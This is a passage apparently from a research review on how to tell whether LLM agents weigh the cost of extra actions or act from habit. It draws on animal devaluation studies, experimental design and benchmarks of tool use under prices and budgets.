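Habit predicts a flat curve, but a flat curve can have several other causes. The costs may be too small to change behaviour. In the example, a weigher makes 60 checks at prices of 0.1, 1 and 4 points, because none exceeds the smallest positive benefit. The costs can also be large but too close together. The weigher makes ten checks at any price between 15 and 40, so an experimenter who tried 16, 25 and 39 would find a flat curve.

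A limit may also be too loose to constrain the agent at any level tested. Or the agent may have ignored the number, perhaps because it came early in a long prompt or the prompt did not explain how points related to success. Asking the agent to repeat the number would show whether it could retrieve it, but not whether it had considered it when choosing. An agent might also know the number and not care about it, if nothing in its goal makes points matter.

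*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) uses costs that rule out some of these explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw streams of 60 items of eight types, and could pay once to collect all later items of the same type, each worth one point. The common types appeared roughly 13 to 23 times and the rare ones one to six times, so a charge of 10 points was worth paying for a common type but not for a rare one. At 24 points, almost nothing was worth buying. The model became more selective at higher charges when the items were coloured balls, but when they were mathematics problems and each purchase required code, it kept buying at nearly every opportunity.

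The charges in the coding version were large enough that their size doesn't explain the flat curve, and the ball version showed that the model could respond to them. The model could still have acted from habit when writing code, overlooked the charge, or overestimated how often a type would return, and the flat curve doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Designing the experiment

Experimenters should first estimate the cost at which a weigher would switch, then choose several costs on both sides of it. For the 100 tasks, a useful set would include at least one cost below 5 points, one between 5 and 15, one between 15 and 40, and one above 40. A cost of zero is also useful because the prompt can keep the same wording and change only the number, as in "Each check costs 0 points" and "Each check costs 20 points". Experimenters can then compare the zero-cost prompt with one that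 doesn't mention cost to see the effect of mentioning it.

Almost any added sentence can change what an agent does. Nabi and colleagues found that coding agents repaired 53.5% of programs under a hidden budget and 60.7% when the prompt also contained an unrelated sentence about a batch of tasks. Without that comparison, they might have credited a similar gain to information about the budget. They tested only one such sentence, and it mentioned an evaluation, so its content may also have had some effect. The safest test keeps the wording fixed and changes only the number.

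Even when the wording is fixed, the agent can still draw conclusions from the number itself. Gui and Toubia suggest telling the model that the price was drawn at random and from what range. This reduced the error in predicting human purchases for every model they tested, by between 1% and over 60%. A similar sentence could stop an agent from assuming that an expensive search is a good one. It would also tell the agent that it was in an experiment, which might change its behaviour in other ways. Comparing trials with and without the sentence would show whether it did.

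The agent should face the same tasks at every price. If the harder tasks happened to have lower prices, the agent could take fewer actions as prices rose even if it ignored cost. Wang and Xu reused the same 24 streams at each charge, so every stream served as its own comparison. Each run should start afresh, because an agent might find a price of 10 expensive if it remembered a price of 1, but cheap if it remembered 50. Both the price for each run and the order of the runs should be random. Otherwise a model update halfway through could look like an effect of price.

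Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so each task needs several runs at each price. Nabi and colleagues ran each of their 136 main tasks four times per condition, giving 544 runs. Four runs on an easy task will tend to go the same way, so the runs are not all independent. To account for this, they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

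Researchers need a separate test before they can call a curve flat. As *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* points out, a result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and testing whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), researchers should choose the margin before seeing the data. In the usual version of the test, they can call a difference negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

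In the 100-task example, a weigher makes 60 fewer checks at a price of 50 than at a price of 1, so an equivalence margin of 10 checks would be strict enough. If an agent makes four fewer checks at the higher price, with an interval from nine fewer to one more, the whole interval falls within that margin and the curve is flat for practical purposes. If the interval instead runs from 30 fewer to 22 more, the result is inconclusive. Showing equivalence between prices of 16 and 39 would not distinguish the agent from a weigher, because a weigher's curve is also flat over that range.

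The test also covers only the outcome that researchers measure. Nabi and colleagues set a margin of ten percentage points for the share of programs repaired. Under their medium budget, stating the budget changed that share by between −6.2 and +0.7 points compared with the unrelated sentence (95% confidence interval), so any effect on success was within that margin. The agents may still have taken more or fewer extra actions, because agents can change how much they do and succeed just as often.

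### Runs that a limit cuts short

A limit on searches, unlike a simple price, can reduce the number an agent makes without changing any of its decisions. Suppose an agent makes eight searches on every task from habit. Under limits of 10, 6, 4 and 2 searches, it will make 8, 6, 4 and 2, which looks like a dose-response curve. A price can have the same effect if it drains a budget and the run ends when the budget is empty.

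In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, a limit that the agents did not know about reduced average use from 10,088 tokens per run to 630. The software stopped 253 of the 544 runs at the limit. Someone who saw only the token counts might have concluded that the agents had become much more economical. In the comparison group, 136 of the 544 runs also hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, so that group's average would probably have been higher without the ceiling.

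Leaving out the stopped runs does not solve this. Suppose an agent makes two searches on half of its tasks and eight on the other half, an average of five. Under a limit of four, the average over all runs falls to three. If researchers discard the runs that the software stopped, only the two-search runs remain, and the average falls to two. Both averages are lower than five even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

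A better method is to examine the decisions the agent made before reaching the limit. After each search, researchers can calculate the share of ongoing runs in which the agent searched again. With a limit of four searches, they can compare this share after the first, second and third searches with the share at the same points when there is no limit. The habitual searcher continues at the same rate in both conditions. An agent that responds to the limit may stop sooner, before the software forces it to.

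Statisticians call a stopped run a censored observation: it shows that the agent would have made at least four searches, but not how many. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this idea to agents, in order to score their forecasts of their own success. They record

$$Z = \min(T^*, C), \qquad \Delta = \mathbf{1}(T^* \le C)$$

where $T^*$ is the step at which the outcome of the task would be settled, $C$ is the step at which the software stops the run, and $\Delta$ records whether the outcome came first. For counts of extra actions, $T^*$ would be the step at which the agent would have stopped by itself. Their method assumes that, for a given task, the stopping rule is unrelated to when the run would have ended. A fixed limit can satisfy this assumption if the agent does not know about it. A monitor that stops runs when they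 seem to be going badly violates it, because the runs it stops may be the very ones that would have lasted longest. If the agent does know the limit, $T^*$ may itself change with $C$, and that change is what the experiment is trying to detect.

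## Habit and how to distinguish it from weighing

When an agent makes as many checks at a high price as at a low one, it may be acting from habit, or it may consider every check worth the price. Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats that press levers for food, and solved it by changing how much the rats valued the food.

In research on animal learning, an action is goal-directed if the animal performs it for the outcome it expects. An action is a habit if a cue triggers it because the action earned rewards when that cue was present before, whatever the outcome is worth now. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) use the same definitions for AI agents in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that an action can come from a goal, a habit or both together, so watching a rat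 press a lever doesn't reveal why it presses.

### Outcome devaluation

The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters train an action, make its outcome worthless, and then see whether the animal still performs the action when no reward arrives. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes a typical procedure. Rats learned to press a lever for food, then received 40 free deliveries of the same food on each of three days. One group then got an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other got harmless saline. The next day, the rats had ten minutes with the lever and no food. In a final session, pressing earned food again, which let the experimenters confirm that the lithium chloride group no longer valued it.

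In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) had hungry rats earn one food by pressing a lever and gave them a different food regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others, the controls, an aversion to the free food, so a general effect of illness would have slowed both groups. In two experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls when no food arrived. The two aversions were about equally strong, so the rats must have learned which food the lever produced.

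Withholding the food during the test is essential, because a habit can also fade through experience. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, associate habits with stored estimates of how good each action is. For a single lever press, a simple rule for updating the estimate is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(r - Q)$$

where $Q$ is the stored value of pressing, $r$ is the value of what the press just produced, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose $Q$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1. Falling ill after eating free food doesn't change $Q$, because the rat wasn't pressing. If presses then produced the spoiled food, worth 0, $Q$ would drop to 0.9 after one press and about 0.35 after ten, and even a purely habitual rat would slow down. With no food at all, $Q$ drops just as fast in rats that still like the food. A difference between the groups must then come from the rats combining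 two facts: the lever produces this food, and this food is now bad.

Rats often stop passing this test after long training and keep pressing for food they no longer want. The usual explanation is that working out an action's consequences each time takes effort, while a stored value is quick to look up and becomes accurate with practice. Long training doesn't always create habits, though. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people through overtraining.

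### Making each reward take more work

Devaluation changes the benefit of an action. The closest precedent in animal research for raising an action's cost is the demand curve. The experimenter might require 1, 10, 50 or 200 presses per pellet in different sessions, and plot how many pellets the rat earns at each requirement. Economists summarise the response as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in pellets earned divided by the percentage change in presses required per pellet.

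Suppose a rat earns 100 pellets when each takes 10 presses, and 80 when each takes 20. Its consumption has fallen by 20% while the price has doubled, for an elasticity of −0.2, but it has pressed 1,600 times instead of 1,000. When the price is a number of actions, an agent can act more as the price rises and still be responding to it. If a search engine returned half as many results per query, a research agent might run more searches and still end up with less information. Experimenters can avoid this problem by charging points for each search and leaving the search unchanged.

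In a progressive-ratio schedule, the work increases within a session. A rat might have to make 5 presses for the first pellet, 10 for the second, 15 for the third, and so on. The last requirement the rat completes before giving up is its breakpoint. If each press takes effort $e$ and a pellet is worth $v$, a rat that weighs the two keeps going as long as $ne < v$, where $n$ is the number of presses required. A software agent could lose 1 point for the first search, 2 for the second and 4 for the third.

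Raising the price during a run takes fewer runs than measuring a full response curve, but the result is harder to interpret. A rat gets fuller as it eats, and an agent has less left to learn after each search, so either might have stopped when it did even if the price had stayed the same. Experimenters would need comparison runs with a constant price.

A high breakpoint also doesn't show whether the agent values the outcome or has a strong habit. According to *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, how often an animal performs a well-trained action depends mainly on the link between the action and the reward, while how well the action survives disruption depends mainly on the link between the surroundings and the reward. If AI agents work the same way, a coding agent might keep running tests at high prices because it was rewarded in code repositories during training, even if the tests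 themselves contributed little to the reward.

### Why the two tests need each other

A habit can weaken when an action becomes more expensive. Suppose an agent's training included many prompts with prices, and it learned to search when the prompt says "1 point" but not when it says "50 points". Its response curve would slope downwards like that of an agent that weighs, although it never estimates what a search would add. An agent that does weigh might search at every price the experimenter tries if it is checking a drug dose, because a mistake would be so serious.

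Devaluation separates these two agents. The experimenter could lock the final answer and tell the agent that no search can change it. The agent checking the dose would then stop searching, while the one that had learned a response to each price would still search when a search costs 1 point.

| Agent | When the price rises | When the action can no longer help |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs benefit against cost | Acts less | Stops |
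| Weighs, but values the action above every price tested | No change | Stops |
| Considers the benefit and ignores the cost | No change | Stops |
| Fixed habit | No change | Continues |
| Habit that depends on the stated price | Acts less | Continues |

Devaluation alone is not enough either. An agent that ignores costs and searches whenever a search might help passes the devaluation test, but it would spend $100 to settle a question worth one cent. To distinguish it from an agent that weighs costs but has a lot at stake, the price of a search must exceed the value of the answer.

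An agent that continues after devaluation may also have missed or disbelieved that the answer is locked. *Stimulus control of habits* describes how experimenters checked whether devaluation had registered with rats, by bringing the food back at the end and counting the pellets left uneaten. Researchers testing an agent could ask a separate copy whether another search could affect the result, since asking the agent itself during the run might prompt it to reconsider.

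### How training could create a habit of doing more

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can encourage unneeded actions, because it cannot tell which steps in a successful attempt mattered. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* used a common method in which a model attempts the same problem many times. Each attempt gets an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

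where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and eight of 16 attempts succeed. Each success has an advantage of 1, and training makes every step in it more likely, including tool calls that contributed nothing. If attempts with more calls succeed slightly more often, calling becomes more likely in general.

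The method also skips problems the model always gets right, because every attempt at them earns the same reward. The model needs a tool least on these problems, so training may never discourage the tool calls it makes on them.

To measure unnecessary calls, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* first had 16 models solve grade-school maths problems eight times each without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model got it right in at least half of its attempts. The models could then choose whether to use a Python interpreter. They made an average of 0.93 calls per simple problem when three groups of models were weighted equally, and the plain average over the 16 models is about 0.87. GLM-4.6 made 0.09 calls per simple problem and GPT-5.2 made 0.10, while ReTool-32B, which had learned to use tools through reward training, made 3.09.

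Models called the tool only slightly more often on the hard problems than on the simple ones, by 0.05 to 0.15 calls per problem in the three groups. Yet the tool seemed much more useful on the hard problems. With it, the six leading commercial models gained about 30 percentage points on those and lost about 7 on the simple ones. Some of this contrast is probably regression to the mean, since the same eight attempts seem to have been used both to sort the problems and to score the models without tools. Some calls on simple problems may also have been reasonable, because a model could fail a "simple" problem up to half the time.

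A model's call rate may barely change with need because of habit or, as *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* proposes, because the model underestimates what it knows. The paper estimated this knowledge by having models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. With tools available, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had solved in more than 90% of those attempts, and often made none on problems it had almost never solved. A model that weighs each call but misjudges its own knowledge could also behave this way.

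Qwen2.5-7B's tool use on competition mathematics roughly tripled during training that rewarded only correct answers. The paper estimated the most calls the problems should reasonably need, based on the most that correct answers had needed before this training. Models of all three sizes tested exceeded that estimate.

The experimenters then continued training with a different reward, which deducted 0.05 per call from correct answers. If a model has a 90% chance of being right without the tool, a first call now increases the expected reward only if it raises that chance above about 92.3%. On three sets of maths problems, the average number of turns with calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy fell by about one point for the smaller model and rose by about one point for the larger one.

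This is good evidence that the reward affects how often models call tools, but weaker evidence about how they decide. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* describes overuse under the old reward as rational because that reward did not penalize calls. But if calls really lower accuracy on simple problems, a model that weighed calls using accurate beliefs would avoid them there even without a penalty. The overuse must then involve false beliefs, habit or both.

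The new reward could have taught the models to compare benefits with costs, or just replaced a habit of calling the tool often with a habit of calling it rarely. Reward training also seems to have left models with fixed policies in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. Telling the retrained models that calls are now free, or ten times as expensive, would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiments covered only mathematics with a Python tool, and habits of searching the web or editing files could develop differently.

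Reward training doesn't have to produce habits. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a network trained by a method that does no planning developed behaviour that resembled planning. A similarly trained model might learn to estimate what a tool call is worth, so we can't tell from the training method alone whether a model's extra calls are habits.

### Hint-following

Taking a stated cost as a request for restraint is often sensible, since a manager who mentions the price of taxis probably wants people to take the bus. But an agent that reads costs this way may skip a check worth 40 points because it costs 1 point.

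Schulz and Scheuber describe a related problem in human experiments: participants who work out what an experiment is meant to show can produce that result. The psychologist Martin Orne called this problem demand characteristics. Language models may be especially prone to it, because they have read so much about how people respond. Schulz and Scheuber asked models to predict the results of a published experiment in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events. Three models from other developers correctly predicted the direction and size of the increase for a human reader. GPT-4 may therefore have given the answers that its training text made likely, without being in any state like anxiety. An agent that reads "each search costs 20 points" could similarly continue a familiar story about an assistant who is asked to economise.

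The most direct check is to vary the number and keep the words the same. However, an agent may read a larger number as a stronger hint to check less, so finding fewer checks at larger numbers doesn't rule out hint-following. Experimenters can address this by including two values at which a weigher should behave the same. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, a weigher makes ten checks at either 16 or 39 points. An agent that makes far fewer at 39 may be reacting to how large the number sounds.

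Another check is a placebo figure, a number unrelated to cost. One prompt might include "each search costs 20 points", and another "the search index holds 20 million pages". If both reduce searching equally, the price itself probably isn't responsible. Nabi and colleagues' unrelated sentence about a batch of tasks served a similar purpose. The placebo should not suggest anything about the tool's quality, because that would give an agent that weighs its actions a reason to respond.

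Experimenters can also attach the cost to something irrelevant, such as "each generated image costs 20 points" in a task that needs no images. The prompt still mentions costs and points, but the cost of a search doesn't change. An agent that weighs costs should search as often as before, while one that treats any mention of cost as a hint to do less may cut back. The points for images have to come from a separate account, because an agent that weighs costs might reasonably search less if it expected to need the same points for images.

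Hint-following complicates devaluation too. "Your answer is locked, so further searches cannot change it" sounds like an instruction to stop, and an agent could obey it even if it had not been searching to improve its answer. A subtler version would include only the fact that the answer is locked, so the agent would have to work out what that means for searching.

### Devaluation in language-model agents

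The closest test so far changes the task instead of the value of the outcome. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took moments from recorded runs and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong, such as selecting a blue product when the new task requires a red one. They measured how often models at several stages of training on recorded runs still took the old action.

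In a household simulation, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2.6% of its responses before training, 11.1% after 20 training steps and 42.9% after 800. The rate was higher after 800 steps than before training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, the rate also rose in all three environments, including from 10.0% to 34.8% in a simulated online shop.

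These results resemble the effect of long training in rats, but the models also paid less attention to the task description over the same training, so they may have overlooked the new task. This doesn't seem to explain the results fully. In one response, a model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with "xxxx" and let models ask what it was. In the household simulation, GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, compared with 28.9% when it didn't. This could be a habit triggered by the situation, or a reasonable guess about what the user wanted.

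A model may know which action is better and still not take it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the relative value of actions from three models' internal activity. In a navigation game, the classifier identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations. The reverse happened in less than 2%. This gap could explain why an agent continues with an action whose outcome it knows to be worthless. But changing the activity along the classifier's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices, so the classifier may have extracted information that the models never use as a value.

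*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) presents a different test of persistence, which gives agents many equivalent tools and silently changes which ones work partway through a run. Because the agent sees its calls fail, the test measures how quickly it adapts. A devaluation test would have to measure the agent's choice before any call fails.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a full devaluation experiment for language-model agents. Experimenters would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, rewarding particular responses to particular cues. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent it is worthless, and test both copies without feedback. They would also ask the copies which outcome each response earns. Nobody had run the experiment when Schulz and Scheuber published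 it in November 2026.

This design was meant to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. If the cause is excessive habit, only the copy with long training should persist, and its knowledge of which outcome each response produces should be intact. If the cause is weak goal-directed control, both copies should persist, and that knowledge should be poor in both. Researchers could study extra actions with the same design, using a search or a test run as the trained response. Comparing several lengths of training would be more informative than comparing two. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) did this with a simulated learner, giving it between 100 and 2,000 practice trials before pressing a lever stopped producing a reward.

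Schulz and Scheuber add a control that animal research cannot use. An untrained copy of the agent, the "told copy", is given a description of the training instead. If this copy also persists, the result could come from what the model has read about habits. They would then disable the pathway that links the cue to the response in the trained model. If habit is responsible, the agent should become sensitive to the outcome's value again. This would be the most informative part of the experiment, but it requires a pathway separable from the rest of the model, and they acknowledge that current models rarely have one.

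## Experiments that put a price on each action

Experimenters put a price on an agent's actions by stating a cost in the prompt or subtracting one from the training reward. Several groups have done this, and their results initially appear contradictory. A small model can work out almost perfectly when a check is worth its cost, but the same model searches almost regardless of the cost when it has to answer trivia questions without reasoning first.

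### A puzzle with a known best answer

*Calibrate-Then-Act* adapts Pandora's box, a classic search problem from economics. One of several boxes holds a prize worth 1, and each box has a known probability of holding it. The agent can commit to a box, which ends the game, or first check whether a box holds the prize. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, so a lower $\gamma$ means each check reduces the reward more.

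The paper's short rule is to commit once the most likely box's probability exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise to check that box. The first half must be right, because an agent that checks even once can earn at most $\gamma$. Below that threshold, the agent has to compare two values:

$$V_{\text{commit}} = q, \qquad V_{\text{check}} = \gamma\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\,V'\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the probability of the most likely box, and $V'$ is the value of playing on with the other boxes if that one is empty.

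Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so committing is worth 0.7. If the agent checks the first box and finds it empty, the other two have chances of two thirds and one third. With a discount factor of 0.8, checking one of those two would identify the right box and give a reward of 0.8, which beats guessing. The first check is therefore worth 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.752, which is more than 0.7, so the agent should check. With a factor of 0.6, guessing the likelier of the last two boxes is better than checking again. The first check is then worth only 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3) = 0.54, so the agent should commit immediately.

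The short rule is slightly inaccurate between these two cases. At a factor of 0.72, it calls for a check because 0.7 is less than 0.72, but that check is worth only about 0.66. For these probabilities, checking becomes the better choice only above a factor of about 0.755. This doesn't affect the results, because the experiment scored agents against the exact comparison.

The agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It played 100 three-box games with discount factors ranging from 0 to 1.

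| Condition | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Perfect play | 100% | 0.649 |

The 23% comes from a condition in which the model never saw the probabilities and could match perfect play only by luck, so it doesn't show that the model failed to weigh its actions. In one game with a factor of 0.2, the model did weigh guessing against checking. It didn't know that one box had a 68% chance, so it assumed that the three boxes were equally likely, calculated that guessing was worth 0.33 and checking about 0.13, and decided to guess.

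The model that saw the probabilities but did not reason seems to act more out of habit. In the same game, it checked box A, which had a 4% chance, then box B, and then guessed C. The two checks cut the prize from 1 to 0.04, while guessing B immediately had an expected value of 0.68. The prompt contained the correct probabilities, so poor estimates can't explain this. A model this small may be unable to do the comparison without writing it out.

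With both probabilities and reasoning, the model played 94% of games optimally. It could not have done this by reacting only to the mention of a cost, since every game mentioned one and the right choice depended on its size. This is strong evidence that a small model can weigh the benefit of a check against its cost. But the model had much more help than an agent gets during a real task. The prompt called it a rational agent, told it to balance gathering information against acting promptly, and supplied every number it needed.

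### Searching and testing when the benefit is uncertain

*Calibrate-Then-Act* then gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 factual questions and let it retrieve a document before answering, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.65. Retrieval is worthwhile only if the chance of a correct answer with the document, multiplied by the discount factor, is higher than the chance without it. The model answered 22.6% of questions correctly when it never retrieved and 57.8% when it always did. An agent weighing retrieval by these averages alone would always retrieve when the factor was above about 0.39 and never when it was below.

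Without reasoning, the model retrieved on 97.7% of questions, at nearly every cost level. With reasoning, it retrieved on 61.4%, and its average reward rose from 0.244 to 0.283, but it responded only weakly to the discount factor. It tended to answer if it produced a plausible candidate answer and to retrieve otherwise. It sometimes mentioned the cost but didn't use it in the decision.

Poor estimates of benefit do not seem to explain this. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points, and since it could correctly answer fewer than a quarter of the questions on its own, most of that error must have been overconfidence. An overconfident model that weighed costs against benefits would retrieve too rarely. Even at the mildest discount, retrieving was worth only about 0.38 on average, so a model that rated its own answer as probably right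 should have answered directly.

Overconfidence therefore can't explain why the model without reasoning retrieved almost every time. Its flat curve suggests habit, unless the confidence it states differs from whatever guides its actions. Poor confidence estimates explain more of the behaviour of the model with reasoning. The experimenters corrected its stated confidence using a separate set of questions and put the corrected figure in the prompt. The model then retrieved much more often when the penalty for retrieving was low and less often when it was high. But its average reward rose only to 0.293, perhaps because the corrected figure still didn't distinguish well between questions the model knew and those it didn't.

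In a third task, the agent had to answer a question about a data file without knowing three features of its format: the column separator, the quotation mark, and whether to skip the first row. It could test one feature at a time or run its code on a guess. File names gave hints, but the most likely value of each feature was right only about 67% of the time. Running code cost half, one, two or four times as much as a test.

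Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.75. An agent could test all three features and then run the code. It could also run the code on its best guess first, which has a chance of about 0.67³ = 0.30 of being right, and follow the first plan only if the guess fails. When two code runs reduce the reward as much as one test, the expected reward is about 0.48 for guessing first and 0.37 for testing first. When one code run reduces the reward as much as four tests, the expected reward is about 0.12 for guessing first and 0.13 for testing first. An agent that weighs its actions should therefore guess first when running code reduces the reward only a little, and test first when it reduces the reward a lot.

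Qwen3-8B always tested something before running code, at all four relative penalties for the two actions. After reinforcement learning on the discounted reward, it made 2.13 tests per task instead of 2.67, but still never ran code first. Even without training, the model ran code first on some tasks when the prompt included estimated probabilities for each format, and it did so more often when the penalty for running code was low.

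The fixed policy looks like habit, though poor estimates could also produce it. An agent that ignored the file name and thought all formats equally likely would have a 1 in 12 chance of guessing right. In the example above, guessing first would be worth slightly less to this agent than testing first, even at the lowest price for code, so it would be right to test first at all four prices.

One recorded run counts against this. The trained model inferred from a file name ending in ".tsv" that tabs probably separated the columns, then decided to test "to be safe" without mentioning what a test cost or weighing its estimate against anything. Still, this was a single run at the highest price for code, where testing first was reasonable anyway.

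Training may have left the policy in place because keeping it lowered average earnings only slightly. The trained model without probabilities earned an average of 0.259, and the one with them earned 0.268. The difference was statistically significant only when running code cost no more than a test.

The experimenters also showed that false beliefs can cause extra actions. They swapped the probabilities of right and wrong formats and made the wrong ones look 95% certain. The trained agent then ran code 2.26 times per task, compared with 1.46 when the estimates were reasonable. Someone who saw only the agent's log could easily have mistaken the extra runs for a habit.

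### Budgets that rise past a tool's price

Each task in *EcoAgent-Bench* comes with a price list and a budget. A local search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70, a "deep research" tool 260 and a call to a human 520. The 304 tasks include 115 questions that an agent can answer properly only by buying deep research, and 72 that it can answer from ordinary search results. Other tasks test whether an agent pays for a stronger model only when it needs one, or stops when a question rests on a false premise.

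The mix of tasks matters because a fixed policy can do well on one kind. A script that always bought the expensive tool, and had access to the correct answers, succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks but on 12.2% of those designed to reward saving.

The experimenters varied the budget and kept the prices fixed. On the 115 questions that needed deep research, answering that way cost about 322 units in total. GPT-5.4 bought deep research on none of them with a budget of 202 units, on one with 370, and on three with 644. The experimenters ran each question only once per budget, so the rise from zero to three could be due to chance.

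An agent that weighed costs and recognised the need for deep research would have started buying it once it became affordable. GPT-5.4 may not have recognised the need, since it made no tool calls in 64% to 79% of these runs. Overconfidence could explain that. It also tended to answer the easy questions from memory and got only 25% of them right, even under lenient marking.

Overconfidence is a weaker explanation for the runs in which GPT-5.4 admitted that it lacked the evidence. In the benchmark's main run, it declined to answer 45 of the 115 questions and never bought deep research. It might have doubted that the tool would help, or read the price list as a request to spend little. The second explanation would fit its spending, which was the lowest of the three models tested this way. But every task mentioned prices, so the results can't show what GPT-5.4 would have done without them.

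In one run with a budget of 480 units, GPT-5.4 also spent in the wrong order. It used 228 units on local and web searches and then gave up with 252 left, eight too few for deep research. Declining to answer was arguably the right choice by then. Its mistake was ignoring the implicit price that a budget limit puts on each search, which is the later actions that the search might rule out.

On the 72 easy questions, the budgets were 90, 240 and 480 units. GPT-5.4 never bought deep research, and Sonnet bought it once, at the highest budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro bought it on one question (1.4%) at each of the two lower budgets and on 14 (19.4%) at the highest. This increase is probably too large to be chance, even with one run per budget.

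*EcoAgent-Bench* calls this response misdirected, because cheap evidence had already answered the questions. But deep research cost 260 units, so Gemini could afford it only at the highest budget. If Gemini treated unspent units as worthless, it had no reason to skip one more check. The benchmark's formula for a good decision subtracts a penalty for every unit spent, so it can count a purchase as wasteful even when the purchase makes sense for an agent trying only to stay within its budget.

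Gemini's jump is therefore evidence against a fixed habit, but it doesn't show much about whether the model weighs prices. It may have bought deep research because it overestimated the chance that the ordinary results were wrong, or because it had money to spend. It also didn't treat the budget as a strict limit, spending an average of 116 units when it had 90. A more direct test would hold the budget at 480 and raise the price of deep research from 50 to 400.

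The experimenters tested newer models on a different version of the benchmark, in which the models worked with files and commands. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, succeeded on 54% of the tasks in groups that often call for spending more and 96% of those that call for saving. However, the software didn't record which priced actions these agents chose, so the experimenters estimated the agents' costs afterwards from running time and changes to files. GPT-5.4 is therefore the newest model with usable spending records from the benchmark, and more capable models released since may behave differently.

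### Choosing between routes to the same result

In *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), agents planned travel in a fixed sequence of steps, such as identifying a preference, searching for candidates and filtering them. Each step had its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25. Other tools combined several steps and cost the sum of the separate prices plus or minus a random amount. Every valid route led to the same answer, so the agents had to find the cheapest route but didn't need to estimate benefits.

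GPT-5 chose the cheapest route on 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 83.7% to 35.2%. Longer tasks have many more possible routes. If there is a single tool for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, five steps allow 15 routes and eight allow 127. The experimenters found that models did better when they wrote out more of the possible routes before choosing.

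The researchers also varied how much the price of a combined tool could differ from the total price of its parts. Models chose better when the price gaps between routes were larger. This is good evidence that the models used the amounts, because neither a fixed habit nor a response to the mere mention of cost would produce better choices as the gaps grew. The models resemble the erratic chooser described earlier, who makes fewer errors as the stakes rise. Every route had the same benefit, so poor estimates of benefit can't explain the remaining errors.

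Changing the prices partway through a task caused more trouble. GPT-5's rate of exact matches fell by about 20 percentage points on tasks where it had been nearly perfect, and to 34.9% in the hardest setting. Banning a tool altered the best route more than changing prices did, but hurt performance less. Agents got a message when they tried to use a banned tool, but no message about the new prices, so some may have kept weighing their actions carefully using the old prices.

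The extra calls are harder to reconcile with the idea that agents weigh each action. In some runs, agents repeated calls or made calls that their route didn't need, although every call had a price and the goal was to spend as little as possible. GPT-5 was good at choosing a route, and most of its overspend came from these extra calls. On eight-step tasks, its average overspend fell by about 90% when the experimenters excluded the runs that contained them.

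A repeated call in this setting gains nothing, because the agent keeps everything it has already obtained. An agent that weighed costs against benefits and had accurate beliefs would never repeat a call. *CostBench* attributes the repeats to a limited awareness of progress, meaning that the agent doesn't keep track of what it has done. That would be another case of false beliefs, but habit would produce the same repeats. Telling the agent before each call exactly which results it already had, and checking whether the repeats stopped, would help distinguish the two explanations.

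### Charging for searches during training

In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) penalized extra searches through the training reward instead of the prompt. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer questions with an optional search tool. The model made several attempts at each question, and a correct attempt earned less reward if it used more searches than the correct attempt with the fewest. The model therefore lost no reward for a search it needed to answer correctly.

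The penalty had three levels. On one set of single-step questions, an attempt that made one unneeded search lost 10%, 50% or all of its reward, depending on the level. The table also includes a model trained without a penalty.

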